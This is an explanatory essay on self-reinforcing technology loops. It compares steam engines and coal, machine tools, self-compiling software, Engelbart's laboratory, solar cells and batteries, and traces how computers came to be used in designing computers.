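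Cheap fuel also gave mine owners little reason to pay for a better engine. Nuvolari cites calculations by the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann, who found that a new Watt pumping engine was worth its higher price only where coal cost more than about 5s. 10d. a ton. Replacing a working Newcomen engine with a Watt was worthwhile only above 11s. 3d. Sales roughly fit this. By 1800, builders had put up 163 Newcomen engines and 20 Watt engines in Northumberland, a coal county, compared with 75 and 56 in Cornwall, where Watt's engine had its first success. Although coal mines had been the market for the early engine, demand for a more efficient one was strongest at mines without coal.

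### The loop, link by link

Savery described the link between engines and mining when it was still slight. "The cheaper water is drawn, the more is the miner encouraged to adventure", he wrote, and he expected his pump to double or treble the mining trade within a few years. He was trying to sell the pump, and he used this argument to persuade the carpenters who built horse-driven pumps that they would gain more work from timbering new shafts than they lost. But his reasoning holds for Newcomen's engine, which closed this part of the loop in 1712 by burning coal to drain a coal mine.

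The amount of extra coal the engines brought up is harder to estimate because the coal trade was already growing. *The Triumvirate*, a 2021 history of coal, iron and steam, finds evidence from 1228 of coal reaching London by sea. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2010), the economic historian Robert Allen dates the trade's real growth to about 1580, when charcoal in London cost twice as much as coal for the same energy. London grew from about 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700, which pushed up the price of wood. Miners had therefore dug deep enough to need better pumps before the steam engine existed.

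Iron began to improve steam engines in 1722, when the Coalbrookdale ironworks in Shropshire started making engine cylinders from cast iron instead of brass. Iron cylinders were cheaper and could be larger. Atmospheric pressure, which pushed the piston, is fixed at about 15 pounds per square inch, so the easiest way to get more power was to use a wider piston. A piston 36 inches across has an area of about 1,000 square inches, which gives a force of 15,000 pounds, less a quarter to a third for friction and imperfect vacuum. Doubling the force takes a piston about 40 percent wider and a foundry that can cast a cylinder to fit it.

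Engines in turn helped to make iron. Ironworks smelted ore with coke, which is baked coal, in furnaces that needed a constant blast of air. Waterwheels drove the bellows but slowed in dry weather. In 1742 Coalbrookdale installed an engine that pumped water back up to a wheel, so the works that made engine cylinders now used an engine itself. This is the clearest closed loop in the early history of steam. It was probably weak, since Shropshire's ironworks used engines mainly to keep waterwheels turning during droughts, and the country built only about eleven engines a year then.

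The boring of cylinders improved later, after Smeaton designed a new boring mill in 1769 and John Wilkinson another in 1774. The accurate cylinders from Wilkinson's mill reduced steam leakage in Watt's engine, though Nuvolari quotes the economist F. M. Scherer, who thought that Watt would have had at least moderate success without them. Much of the founders' skill in casting and boring cylinders came from making cannon for war. There is less evidence that steam engines improved boring in return. Nuvolari says that engines and machine tools developed in close connection, but that historians have studied the connection very little.

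Railways were the last part of the loop to form. In the early nineteenth century Richard Trevithick and others built high-pressure engines that were small enough to move themselves. Locomotives worked at coal mines from about 1804 and became efficient enough for general use around 1825, according to Devereaux. Until then a steam engine was cheap to run only near a coalfield or a port. Railways carried coal inland much more cheaply, which made engines worthwhile in more places, and the railways themselves needed engines, iron and coal. This may well have been the strongest part of the loop, but it began more than ninety years after Newcomen's first engine.

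### More engines before better ones

John Kanefsky and John Robey compiled a list of every known steam engine built in eighteenth-century Britain. From an updated version, Nuvolari counts about four engines a year between 1710 and 1733, and about eleven a year from 1734 to 1774. From 1775 to 1800, he counts 616 Newcomen engines and 479 of Watt's, which comes to at least 42 a year. The full list has 2,279 engines, several hundred more than these counts include, so some of the rates should be higher. The list doesn't include how long each engine ran.

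The engines themselves improved much less steadily. Nuvolari's timeline lists cast-iron cylinders in 1722 and wrought-iron boilers in 1725. It dates only one improvement in the next 36 years, the 1742 arrangement for pumping water back to a wheel, and then more than twenty between 1762 and 1799. Counting inventions is a crude measure, and builders were slowly working out the right proportions for larger engines during the gap. But fuel efficiency followed a similar pattern. Smeaton's engine of 1772 almost doubled the earlier duty, and Watt's later engines nearly tripled Smeaton's.

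For about forty years, the loop produced more engines without making them much better. It probably helped end this period, because Smeaton and Watt both learned from existing engines. Smeaton surveyed those around Newcastle in 1769, built an experimental one at his house and varied one part at a time. Watt began with the model in Glasgow, then gained practical experience installing Newcomen engines in Scotland. But hundreds of engines had been running for decades before anyone did this work, so building more engines was not enough to improve them.

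Money for further development increasingly came from outside the mines. In 1781 Watt's partner Matthew Boulton wrote to him that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "Steam Mill Mad". Of the 496 engines their firm had built by 1800, 62 percent turned machinery and 38 percent pumped. The firm may also have slowed other inventors down. Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, and he and Boulton used it to obstruct Jonathan Hornblower, whose engine expanded the steam in two cylinders in turn and burned about as little coal as Watt's.

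### Why Britain

According to Devereaux, Britain had a rare series of uses that suited the engine at each stage. By the year 1000, forest covered only about 15 percent of England, and the share kept falling. From the sixteenth century people heated their homes with coal because wood was scarce. Miners used up the coal near the surface and dug deeper until water flooded the mines, which created a market for even an inefficient pump. By the time the engine was efficient enough to use away from the coalfields, Britain also had a huge textile industry and new spinning machines that needed rotary power. Three centuries of competition over cannon had taught Europeans to make strong cylinders. Devereaux thinks the Romans could not easily have built Newcomen's engine, even with a design, and would have had no profitable use for it.

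The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* lists early exports of the engine to Hungary, Belgium, Austria, Sweden, Spain and France, but first sales did not always lead to more. The engine at the Dannemora mines in Sweden, finished in 1728, kept breaking down because its parts were badly proportioned for its unusually large cylinder. The owners dismantled it in 1734, and the failure discouraged further attempts to drain Swedish mines by steam.

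Britain may also have adopted steam because its mines had worse pumps than those in central Europe. Nuvolari cites the historian Graham Hollister-Short, who found that by 1600 central European miners could drain mines 700 to 800 feet deep with water-powered pumps. Britain had failed to adopt these pumps, and steam would probably have spread more slowly if it had succeeded. Another historian, J. R. Harris, replied that many British mines were in places where the pumps would have worked poorly. In either case, the engine had less competition in Britain, which supports Devereaux's view that much depended on local circumstances.

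Crawford objects that Devereaux treats Britain's path as the only possible one. In *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, published on The Roots of Progress, he finds it implausible that people would still live in a pre-industrial world today, or in a thousand years, if Britain had had little coal, because inventors at the time were solving problems in so many fields at once. He thinks Rome lacked more general things, such as cast iron, printing, scientific methods and good ways to spread knowledge. He calls these and other conditions "flywheels of progress" and thinks they all turned too slowly in Rome.

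The point about many fields is good, since a coal mine does not explain better clocks or ships. But Crawford's main evidence is a long, smooth curve of world output, which would look much the same whether general problem-solving or a few lucky inventions drove it. His thought experiment also concerns whether industry would ever have developed, while Devereaux mostly explains why it developed when and where it did. Both could be right if a country without coal would still have industrialised, but several centuries later.

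The online essay *Romae Industriae* disputes Devereaux's argument by pointing out that Rome had some of his preconditions. Romans ruled Britain and its coal for over three hundred years, used waterwheels to drain mines in Spain, and used rotary power to grind grain, saw wood and crush ore. But the deep mines they drained mostly produced precious metals and were far from the coal, so an engine like Newcomen's would have needed fuel brought from a distance. The essay suggests that the main thing Rome lacked was the printing press. A reader replied that printing would have been of little use without paper, which the Romans also lacked.

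Allen attributes Britain's lead to prices. In the eighteenth century British wages were among the highest in the world, and energy on the coalfields was very cheap. A machine that burned coal to save labour could therefore be profitable in Newcastle but lose money in Beijing, where fuel was expensive and wages were low. English glassmakers, for example, paid their workers much more than French glassmakers did but spent only a sixth as much on fuel. Allen argues that because invention is mostly the hard work of making an idea practical, people did it where they could expect to profit. In his book of the same title, he names the steam engine among the technologies that were uniquely profitable to invent in Britain.

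Allen's argument would apply to any machine that replaced labour with fuel, so it covers more than one route to industry. It also fits the sales of Watt's engines within Britain, which depended heavily on the price of coal. It explains less well how Britain as a whole differed from its neighbours, because coal cost about the same in Amsterdam as in London and living standards in the Low Countries were also high. Britain differed mainly in having its coalfields. At a mine, the engine often replaced horses, so the price of fodder mattered as well as wages. Allen traces the high wages to Britain's growing foreign trade, which began long before the steam engine, so the wages, like the demand for coal, came from outside the loop.

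### Did the loop start the growth?

A mine owner needed only a flooded mine, cheap coal and customers for more of it to justify buying one of the first Newcomen engines, and all three existed by 1712. The purchase made sense even if the extra coal never fuelled another engine and no ironworks ever used an engine. So the existing coal market started the growth in engine use, and the feedback between engines, coal and iron can at most have strengthened it later.

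Kanefsky's estimates, reproduced by Nuvolari, show roughly how fast the power installed in British mines and factories grew. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from the horsepower figures.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Share of all power | Yearly growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 6% | |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 21% | 5.0% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 47% | 5.2% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 90% | 6.6% |
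| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 98% | 4.3% |

Nuvolari thinks the early shares of steam are somewhat too high, because small mills driven by wind and water probably escaped notice. In these figures, steam power grew at a nearly constant percentage rate from 1760 to 1830, then faster for a few decades before slowing again. The seemingly sudden take-off in the nineteenth century is mostly exponential growth from a small base. The faster growth after 1830 came while railways were spreading and high-pressure engines were replacing older ones, as one would expect if those links had strengthened the loop. But investment and the demand for power also rose, and the table can't separate these causes. It also can't show whether growth changed pace in the first half-century after Newcomen.

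Water power is a rough comparison because it had no similar loop through coal. It grew from 70,000 horsepower in 1760 to 160,000 in 1830, or about 1.2 percent a year, so some of the growth in steam must reflect a general demand for power. Steam grew about four times as fast. The loop may explain some of the difference, but good sites for waterwheels were also running out, while a factory could always add another engine.

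Steam did not drive the rest of the economy at first either. Von Tunzelmann estimated how much more it would have cost to do the engines' work by the next best means, and found that steam saved relatively little until the 1830s. Its effects on the textile industry became substantial only in the 1840s. Before then, the steam engine benefited more from growth in mining, trade and manufacturing than it contributed to that growth. If steam engines had disappeared in 1800, Britain would have lost about a fifth of its mechanical power, and the mines that depended on them would have suffered most.

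### One industrial revolution

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which makes it possible to test ideas about what it required. In the comments on Devereaux's essay, one reader suggested the real breakthrough was using oxen to pull ploughs. Others replied that people in Mexico and the Andes had built large farming societies on maize and potatoes without ploughing animals. Another reader said that someone who knew only about Mesopotamia could easily conclude that farming required wheat.

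Nobody can test the role of coal in the same way, because industrialisation happened once, in Britain, and spread around the world before any other society could develop it separately. Devereaux acknowledges this and says he can't rule out a different route. The history of steam shows that a technology can help to produce more of itself for a century and a half and end up supplying nearly all of a country's mechanical power. It also shows that such a loop doesn't always bring quick improvement, since the engine changed little between the 1720s and the 1760s. But it can't establish that steam power needed the loop to grow, or that another technology with a similar use would take off.

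British counties had different coal prices and industries, so comparing them helps to explain which engine people bought and when. The comparison explains much less about how steam power began, because every county could buy Newcomen's engine once he had invented it, and until the early 1780s all of them depended on the same four ironworks for cast-iron cylinders.

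## Comparison cases from machine tools, solar cells and Engelbart's laboratory

Steam engines and computers aren't enough to show that self-reinforcing uses cause take-offs, because writers chose both examples after the technologies had succeeded. If four out of five technologies that took off had such a use, that would be no evidence if four out of five that never took off had one too. Failures are much less famous, but the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg points out in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically failed at high rates. A fairer comparison includes technologies that helped to make themselves but didn't take off, and technologies that grew fast without helping to make themselves.

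### Machine tools

Machine tools are power-driven machines that cut metal, such as lathes and milling machines. Machinists use them to make parts for other machines, including new machine tools, so the loop is about as direct as a manufacturing loop can be.

A lathe guides its cutter along a slide, and if the slide is slightly crooked, so are the parts it cuts, including slides for new lathes. To make a tool more accurate than the one that produced it, somebody has to measure the error and correct it. The Rhode Island firm Brown and Sharpe started with measuring tools. According to McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, Joseph Brown built a machine in 1850 for marking the lines on rulers, then made precise calipers, and sold his first machine tool only in 1861. The ruler-marking machine was still in the firm's shop in 1916, so not all the equipment used to improve machine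 tools needed frequent replacement.

Machine tool customers pushed accuracy further. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) traces how methods moved from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Milling machines had so many uses in gunmaking that they made up a quarter or more of the machinery in some gun factories in 1880. Albert Pope built his first bicycle in 1878 in a corner of a sewing machine factory. Bicycles needed ball bearings, and only grinding machines could make the hardened steel balls almost perfectly round and equal in size. Locomotive builders later made crankpins on lathes that toolmakers had developed for bicycle hubs.

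Rosenberg called this pattern technological convergence. Many industries need the same few operations, so a toolmaker can use what it learned from one industry in the tools it sells to another. *Technological change in ICT* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies the same idea to computing and describes a loop through customers, most of whom did not make machine tools.

Brown and Sharpe's shipping records can be used to estimate how much of the demand came from toolmakers. The totals below are sums of McDougall's yearly figures.

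| Years | Machines shipped | Known sales to toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1865–69 | 284 | 22 |
| 1870–74 | 507 | 16 |
| 1875–79 | 271 | 8 |
| 1880–84 | 1,010 | 63 |
| 1885–89 | 1,865 | 90 |
| 1890–94 | 2,529 | 194 |
| 1895–99 | 6,506 | 439 |
| 1900–04 | 9,305 | 649 |

Shipments grew fast, by about 9 percent a year between the late 1860s and the early 1880s and about 12 percent a year over the next two decades. But toolmakers bought only about 11 percent of the machines whose buyers McDougall could identify. If every 100 machines sold lead toolmakers to buy another 11, then *k*, as in Fermi's pile, is 0.11, and 100 orders from other buyers result in about 112 orders in total. The records leave out machines that Brown and Sharpe kept for its own use, so *k* could be higher, but even tripling it would raise the total to only about 150.

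McDougall attributes the faster growth to new customers, as makers of bicycles, cash registers and electrical equipment, and government arsenals, began to place large orders after 1885. He also found no marked technical change in the firm's products over time, although the firm used them to make more of the same machines. Sales by the whole American industry rose from $17.9 million in 1901 to $44.3 million in 1910, but fell by 59 percent between 1907 and 1908. If the industry had been its own main customer, sales would hardly have fallen so far when other customers stopped buying.

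These figures count machines and dollars, so they could miss large gains in quality. Ristuccia and Tooze, two economic historians at Cambridge, describe the long-run development of machine tools as incredibly dynamic, and note that mass-producing a bicycle was still a considerable challenge in the late nineteenth century. Carlsson (1983) is closer to McDougall. In *The Machine Tool Industry Problems and Prospects in an International Perspective*, he calls the industry "tiny but crucial" and describes more than a century of evolutionary progress.

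American data from later decades also show no sign of a runaway loop. Duke and Brand (1981) found that output per hour in the machine tool industry rose by 1.1 percent a year from 1958 to 1980, compared with 2.8 percent in manufacturing as a whole. One reason was that firms kept skilled workers on during slumps, which lowers output per hour even when the tools are just as good. Still, if better machine tools strongly sped up the making of machine tools, one would expect the industry's output per hour to grow faster than average.

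### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run. An optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster without changing what it does. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it translates, then run it on its own code.

Suppose the compiler takes 100 seconds to translate its own code, and the program that comes out does the same job in 80 seconds. When the programmers run this faster compiler on the same code, it produces an exact copy of itself, and further rounds change nothing. The loop strength is zero because a faster compiler does not find better optimisations. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to the friend who buys a single bond.

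Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that searches for optimisations until its time runs out. A faster version could search further and might find more. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster, and that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. The second round then brings the total gain to 24 percent and the third to 24.8 percent, but the total never exceeds 25 percent. Each round adds a fifth of what the previous one added, so this is the same sum as for Fermi's pile with *k* = 0.2, which gives 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

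The limit comes partly from the compiler's fixed method. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could change its method. It searched for good designs by following rules of thumb, and it could revise these rules, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a person before. But according to Yudkowsky, its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules. Its ability to change everything about itself helped little because it was poor at finding useful changes.

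### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, planned a loop of improvement that included people, in which his team would build tools for its own work and use them to build better tools. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, proposed research on using computers to help people understand complex situations, pick out what mattered and solve problems. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and teleconferencing.

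Forty years later, Hanson used the programme as a test case in a debate about self-improving machines, which he, Yudkowsky and colleagues published as a book. He had imagined a company that uses each of its tools to improve the others until it is far ahead of the rest of the world. He thought Engelbart came closest to trying this. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools reinforce one another, knew in some detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for many years. Hanson asked what odds a sensible observer would have given this team of taking over the world. Since the team did not come close, the example suggests that even a correct and detailed account of how tools improve one another is weak evidence that whoever has the tools will pull ahead.

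Yudkowsky thought the loop was too weak for two main reasons. First, the tools helped with the visible part of thinking, such as moving text around, but not with having good ideas. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing goes into handling the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. Second, the team depended on the rest of the world for most of its technology. A group that creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, and becomes 50 percent more productive, speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent.

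These two factors multiply, like the elasticities in a long loop. If a tool speeds up a tenth of a team's work, and the team makes a hundredth of the technology it needs, the tool has about a thousandth of the effect it would have if it sped up everything. This is also why selling the tools made more sense than keeping them secret, since a secret tool could speed up only the team's own small share.

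Yudkowsky had suggested that modern computers make an office worker only about 10 percent more productive than one in 1950. Hanson doubted this, especially for making better computer tools. He also objected, under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that it makes no sense to call Engelbart "not recursive enough" if a loop is simply present or absent. Loop strength comes in degrees, which answers the second objection, but it doesn't settle how productive the tools made anyone. Yudkowsky's percentages were guesses, and neither he nor Hanson had measurements of how much faster Engelbart's team built its later tools than its earlier ones.

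Arguably, nobody properly tried Engelbart's programme either. According to *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution* (Karabeg, 2014), he felt at the end of his life that others had put only about 3.6 percent of his ideas into practice. But he expected people to train for his system and to type on a one-handed keyboard while the other hand held the mouse, which most computer users never learned to do. A loop that works only after everyone retrains has a bottleneck, and any estimate of the loop's strength should include the effort needed to remove it.

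A reader of the debate argued that Engelbart's tools did take off, but across the whole of society, since engineers everywhere now use their descendants. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that mice did take over the world, but through a broad, slow spread that merged into ordinary economic growth. This seems right, and it makes the laboratory evidence about small groups more than about computers. A self-improvement loop can be far too weak to carry one team ahead of everybody else and still matter when it runs through an entire industry.

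### Solar cells

Solar cells do not design solar cells, and the factories that make them can run on power from any source. Engineers at Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, and for decades cells were used mainly for small applications such as satellites, remote equipment and pocket calculators. Governments then subsidised larger installations, notably in Japan and in Germany, where a law from 2000 guaranteed a high price for solar electricity.

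The industry measures solar panels by their peak power, the output in strong sunlight. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026), a survey by the engineering association VDMA, manufacturers had shipped a total of 3.1 gigawatts by the end of 2003, as much as they shipped in two days in 2025. By the end of 2025 the total was 3,178 gigawatts, about a thousand times the 2003 figure. It had doubled ten times in 22 years, growing by an average of 37 percent a year.

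Prices fell along a learning curve, which relates a product's price to the total amount ever made. If *Q* is that total and *P* the price, the curve is

*P* = *P*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*),

where *P*₀ and *Q*₀ are the price and total at some starting date. The learning rate is the percentage by which the price falls each time *Q* doubles, which is 1 − 2^(−*b*). ITRPV puts it at 26 percent for 1976 to 2025, so *b* is about 0.43, and gives an average price of $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025. Kim (2025), in *Scaling Solar*, gives a learning rate of only about 20 percent and a total price fall of about 99.8 percent since 1975. The difference between the two rates matters over many doublings. Ten doublings cut the price by 95 percent at a rate of 26 percent, but by 89 percent at a rate of 20 percent, which leaves the panels more than twice as expensive.

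Cheaper panels sell better, and this closes the loop. Suppose a price cut of one percent raises yearly sales by *ε* percent. If nothing else affects sales, then

d*Q*/d*t* ∝ *P*^(−*ε*) ∝ *Q*^(*bε*),

so the loop strength, with *Q* as the measure of the technology, is *b* × *ε*. With a learning rate of 26 percent, *ε* must be at least 2.3 for sales to keep growing exponentially without help. With a rate of 20 percent, it must be at least 3.1. These are demanding values, since most buyers would have to be waiting for a slightly lower price. Subsidies get around the problem by raising sales at any given price, so a loop well below the threshold can still go with fast growth for as long as governments keep adding support.

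A learning curve does not prove that production causes the price to fall. Low prices also raise production, and research elsewhere could have made panels cheaper anyway. When total shipments grow by 37 percent a year, a learning rate of 26 percent gives the same price curve as a steady fall of 13 percent a year from any cause. PV Tech's *BNEF*, a news report on research by BloombergNEF, also says that manufacturers were selling panels at or below cost. At the end of 2025, by ITRPV's figures, factories could make about twice as many panels a year as they shipped. Part of the recent fall in prices therefore came from overcapacity, though the average price rose by about a cent per watt in 2025.

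Estimates of the solar capacity installed by the end of 2025 range from ITRPV's 2,844 gigawatts to about 3,000 gigawatts in IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026). Capacity took two years to grow from 1,000 to 2,000 gigawatts, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. But IEA-PVPS reports that growth in the annual market fell from 93 percent in 2023 to about 30 percent in 2024 and 16 percent in 2025. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports a central forecast of 612 gigawatts of new installations in 2026, 8 percent less than in 2025.

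Price declines along the learning curve also slow when sales stop growing. Manufacturers shipped 703 gigawatts in 2024 and 706 in 2025. At that pace, cumulative shipments will take four and a half years to double again, twice the average since 2003, so the next 26 percent cut in price would also take twice as long. IRENA (2026), the intergovernmental agency for renewable energy, finds that the cost of solar electricity has begun to stabilise at about $44 per megawatt-hour and expects it to fall less steeply up to 2035.

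### Batteries and screens

Solar panels follow the money route almost entirely. Rawlins's example of batteries and flat screens in *Moths to the Flame* is slightly different, because a battery is of little use to a battery designer. Batteries and screens could not start the loop until they were good enough for another product, the portable computer.

This gives a possible reason for dormancy that does not depend on the technology improving itself. Portable computers might not sell with a battery that lasts twenty minutes but might find a market with one that lasts two hours. Other buyers can help pay for the improvement, as video camera makers did for batteries and bicycle makers did for grinding methods.

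Batteries have since found larger markets, including storage for power grids, and are still getting cheaper fast. IRENA reports that the installed cost of large four-hour battery systems fell by nearly 30 percent in 2025. As with solar panels, the fall partly reflects overcapacity in China, according to PV Tech, so it overstates how much manufacturers have improved at making batteries.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

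Whether a technology needs a self-reinforcing use to grow fast depends partly on how broadly one defines such a use. If the technology has to help design or make itself, the answer is no, because solar panels grew a thousandfold in 22 years without doing so. If helping to pay for better versions also counts, solar panels and batteries both qualify, but so does nearly every product that sells at a profit, and the definition no longer distinguishes the technologies that take off.

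A self-reinforcing use is not enough to make a technology take off, on either definition. The self-compiling compiler is the clearest counterexample because a lack of money, bad management or stubborn customers cannot explain its failure. Machine tools are a weaker counterexample because their sales did grow quickly for decades, though mostly for other reasons. Engelbart's laboratory is weaker still because it is unclear how much of his plan was carried out.

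Using a technology to improve itself can matter a great deal to its takeoff without being necessary or sufficient, just as fertiliser can for a good harvest. So these cases don't refute the claim that computers took off partly because engineers used them to design computers. To support that claim, we would need to estimate how much more slowly computers would have improved if engineers hadn't used them this way.

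The cases are not a random sample either. Yudkowsky and Hanson chose Engelbart and the compiler to make points in an argument, and solar power attracts attention because it succeeded. A proper test would start from a list of technologies made before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as all the patents of a given year, and record which had a self-reinforcing use. It would probably reveal many more weak loops like the one in machine tools, because engineers tend to use what they make even when it helps only a little.

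## How computers came to be used to design computers

In the early 1820s Charles Babbage began work on the Difference Engine, a machine of brass and steel that would calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition and print them. The British government spent about £17,000 on it and gave up in 1842. By then Babbage was designing the Analytical Engine, which would have followed instructions on punched cards and could in principle have done any calculation. He finished neither machine, but in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a working version of the calculating part of a later Difference Engine from his drawings.

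Difference engines faced obstacles besides money. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, had one working by 1853. They sold it to an observatory in Albany, New York, and the British government bought a copy, but they found little further demand. The machine was useful only to people who needed new tables, and new tables did not help anyone build a better machine.

Babbage's designs were drawings of wheels and levers, and much of the difficulty in building them was cutting thousands of metal parts accurately. He invented a notation that recorded how the parts moved, but only people could read it. In 1854 the mathematician George Boole published an algebra of true and false statements, and in 1938 the engineer Claude Shannon showed that it also describes circuits made of switches. Engineers could then write a circuit as a set of equations, and by the 1950s electronic computers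 had enough memory and speed to check them.

### Checking equations and wiring cabinets

*A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design* (Cray and Kisch, 1954) describes how engineers at Remington Rand Univac in Minnesota used a Univac 1103 computer to help design new computers. The 1954 date is approximate, since the dblp bibliography lists the paper among 1956 conference papers.

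A new computer needed several hundred to several thousand standard switching units. For each unit, the designer wrote an equation that listed the signals going into it. Writing the equations took weeks or months, and Cray and Kisch had not seriously tried to automate it. A typist then punched the equations onto paper tape, and the 1103 computer checked them against the limits of the hardware. For example, a unit could take at most four "or" inputs, each combining at most four "and" inputs, and the signals it combined had to arrive at the same time. Checking several thousand equations took several weeks by hand and several hours by computer.

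The 1103 also simulated the new machine. The designer typed a pattern of 1s to show which buttons on the control panel to press. The computer then solved all the equations for each tick of the clock and printed the state of the panel's lights as 0s and 1s. This let designers simulate running simple programs on the new machine before it was built.

Finally, the 1103 computed where each unit should go. One chassis held up to 180 units, so a machine with 2,000 units needed twelve chassis. A poor arrangement would have meant long wires and too many connections between chassis. The software printed several hundred pages of wiring instructions in a few hours. Cray and Kisch didn't measure how much time the whole system saved, but they wrote that designers could now work out several versions of a machine in full and compare them.

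IBM first used computers in design to handle paperwork. In *Design Automation in IBM*, Case, Correia and colleagues (1981) recall that draughtsmen drew the circuit diagrams of the company's 700 series and engineers marked later changes on the prints by hand. The diagrams became hard to keep accurate as the machines grew more complex. In 1958 two IBM engineers wrote a program that tracked the changes to each product. IBM then began to store the diagrams as data, and after several years of work the software's drawings looked as good as the draughtsmen's.

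Once the diagrams were stored as data, other programs could use them. One program worked out the roughly 800 wires on the back of each panel and produced instructions for an automatic wiring machine, so no one had to redraw the design for the factory.

Case and colleagues also list the computers that ran the design software for each generation of IBM's circuits.

| Circuit technology | Typical large computer | Logic circuits | Design software ran on |
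|---|---|---|---|
| Individual transistors on small cards | 7094 II | 9,000 | 704, 705 |
| Small circuit modules and early chips | 3033 | 90,000 | 7094, System/360 |
| Chips with hundreds of circuits | 3081 | 460,000 | System/370 |

The table lists the 7094 series first as a product and then as a tool for designing its successors. It doesn't measure how much the software helped, but engineers relied on it more over time. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that the 3081 was IBM's first product to depend on simulation to check its logic, and that simulation found 84 percent of the logic design problems before anyone built the hardware.

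### Chips drawn by hand

Engineers automated the design of chips later than the design of the cabinets around them. One or two engineers with slide rules or calculators could design an early integrated circuit, according to the Computer History Museum's *How Many Engineers Does it Take to Design an IC?* A layout specialist then drew the masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip, on plastic sheets.

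The Computer History Museum's *1966* records that by that year James Koford's group at IBM was entering circuit modules on graphic displays, checking them for errors and converting them into mask patterns automatically. Koford then moved to the chip maker Fairchild, where he helped apply the method to chips. In 1967 Fairchild introduced gate arrays, wafers of unconnected transistors that software helped wire up for each customer. Fairchild and Motorola also offered chips assembled from standard cells, which were small ready-made circuits stored in a computer library. The original suppliers abandoned these methods in the early 1970s, largely because computing time cost too much, according to the Computer History Museum's *1967*. Two newer firms, VLSI Technology, founded in 1979, and LSI Logic, founded in 1981, revived them successfully.

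Intel's engineers did most of their design work in the 1970s with pencil and paper, as Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*. They drew each circuit transistor by transistor, and draughtsmen turned the drawings into layouts. Computers stored and checked the layouts, but people decided where each shape went. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *CAD tools appear*, layout computers were so expensive that full-time operators, rather than the designers, copied in the hand-drawn layouts.

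Intel had no logic design tools in 1974, Volk, Stoll and Metrovich write in *Recollections of Early Chip Development at Intel*. New engineers learned all the company's design software in half an hour. It included a circuit simulator, which calculates how voltages change over time, but the central computer was too small to simulate a whole circuit and sometimes crashed every fifteen minutes. While designing the 8085 and 8086 processors between 1975 and 1977, engineers simulated pieces of 5 to 20 transistors and combined the results by hand. The 8086 had 29,000 transistors, so simulating the whole chip once in pieces of 20 would have taken 1,450 runs.

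By 1979, laying out chips by hand was becoming a bottleneck. Bill Lattin of Intel estimated in *VLSI Design Methodology* (Lattin, 1979) that a layout designer could draw, check and correct only five to ten transistors a day. He expected chips to have more than 100,000 transistors by 1982. At the existing rate, laying out such a chip would take 60 person-years and debugging it another 60.

Lattin proposed using more repeated structures, so that people could draw a cell once and copy it. He measured regularity by dividing the number of transistors on a chip by the number that someone had to draw. People drew only 6,600 of the 8086's 29,000 transistors, a ratio of 4.4. He thought a ratio between 10 and 20 could cut the 60 years of layout to five. Much of this gain would come from changing how people designed chips, with only modest help from computers.

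Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox made a similar approach widely available in their 1979 textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems*. They taught a simplified method based on regular structures and clear rules, so people who designed computer systems could also design chips. Their book also inspired Intel's engineers to separate what a circuit does from how fast it does it. As long as the clock ticks slowly enough for every signal to settle, a designer can check the logic without calculating the exact timing, and someone else can check the timing later.

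### From written description to mask

A small circuit illustrates the work that the software eventually took over. A selector with inputs *a*, *b* and *s* has an output *y* that equals *a* when *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0. A designer can describe it in a hardware description language, a programming language for circuits, by writing roughly "if *s* then *y* = *a*, else *y* = *b*".

A logic simulator runs this description before any circuit exists. Three inputs give only eight cases to check, but each extra input or memory element doubles the number. A circuit with 64 of them has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases. A computer that checked a billion a second would need almost 600 years, so engineers must choose which cases to simulate or use software that proves two descriptions equivalent.

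Logic synthesis turns the description into gates, the small circuits that perform operations such as "and" and "or". Engineers used to do this themselves. The selector's equation is

*y* = (*s* AND *a*) OR (NOT *s* AND *b*).

A NAND gate gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The software can build the selector from three NAND gates and an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Gate 1 combines *s* and *a*, gate 2 combines the inverted *s* with *b*, and gate 3 combines the outputs of gates 1 and 2. In CMOS, the usual type of chip circuit, the whole selector takes 14 transistors.

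A timing program then adds up the delays. A change in *a* passes through two gates, while a change in *s* can pass through three parts. If each takes one unit of time, each clock tick has to last at least three units. Intel's engineers once found most of the slowest paths only after the factory had made the chip, by lengthening individual clock ticks until the error disappeared.

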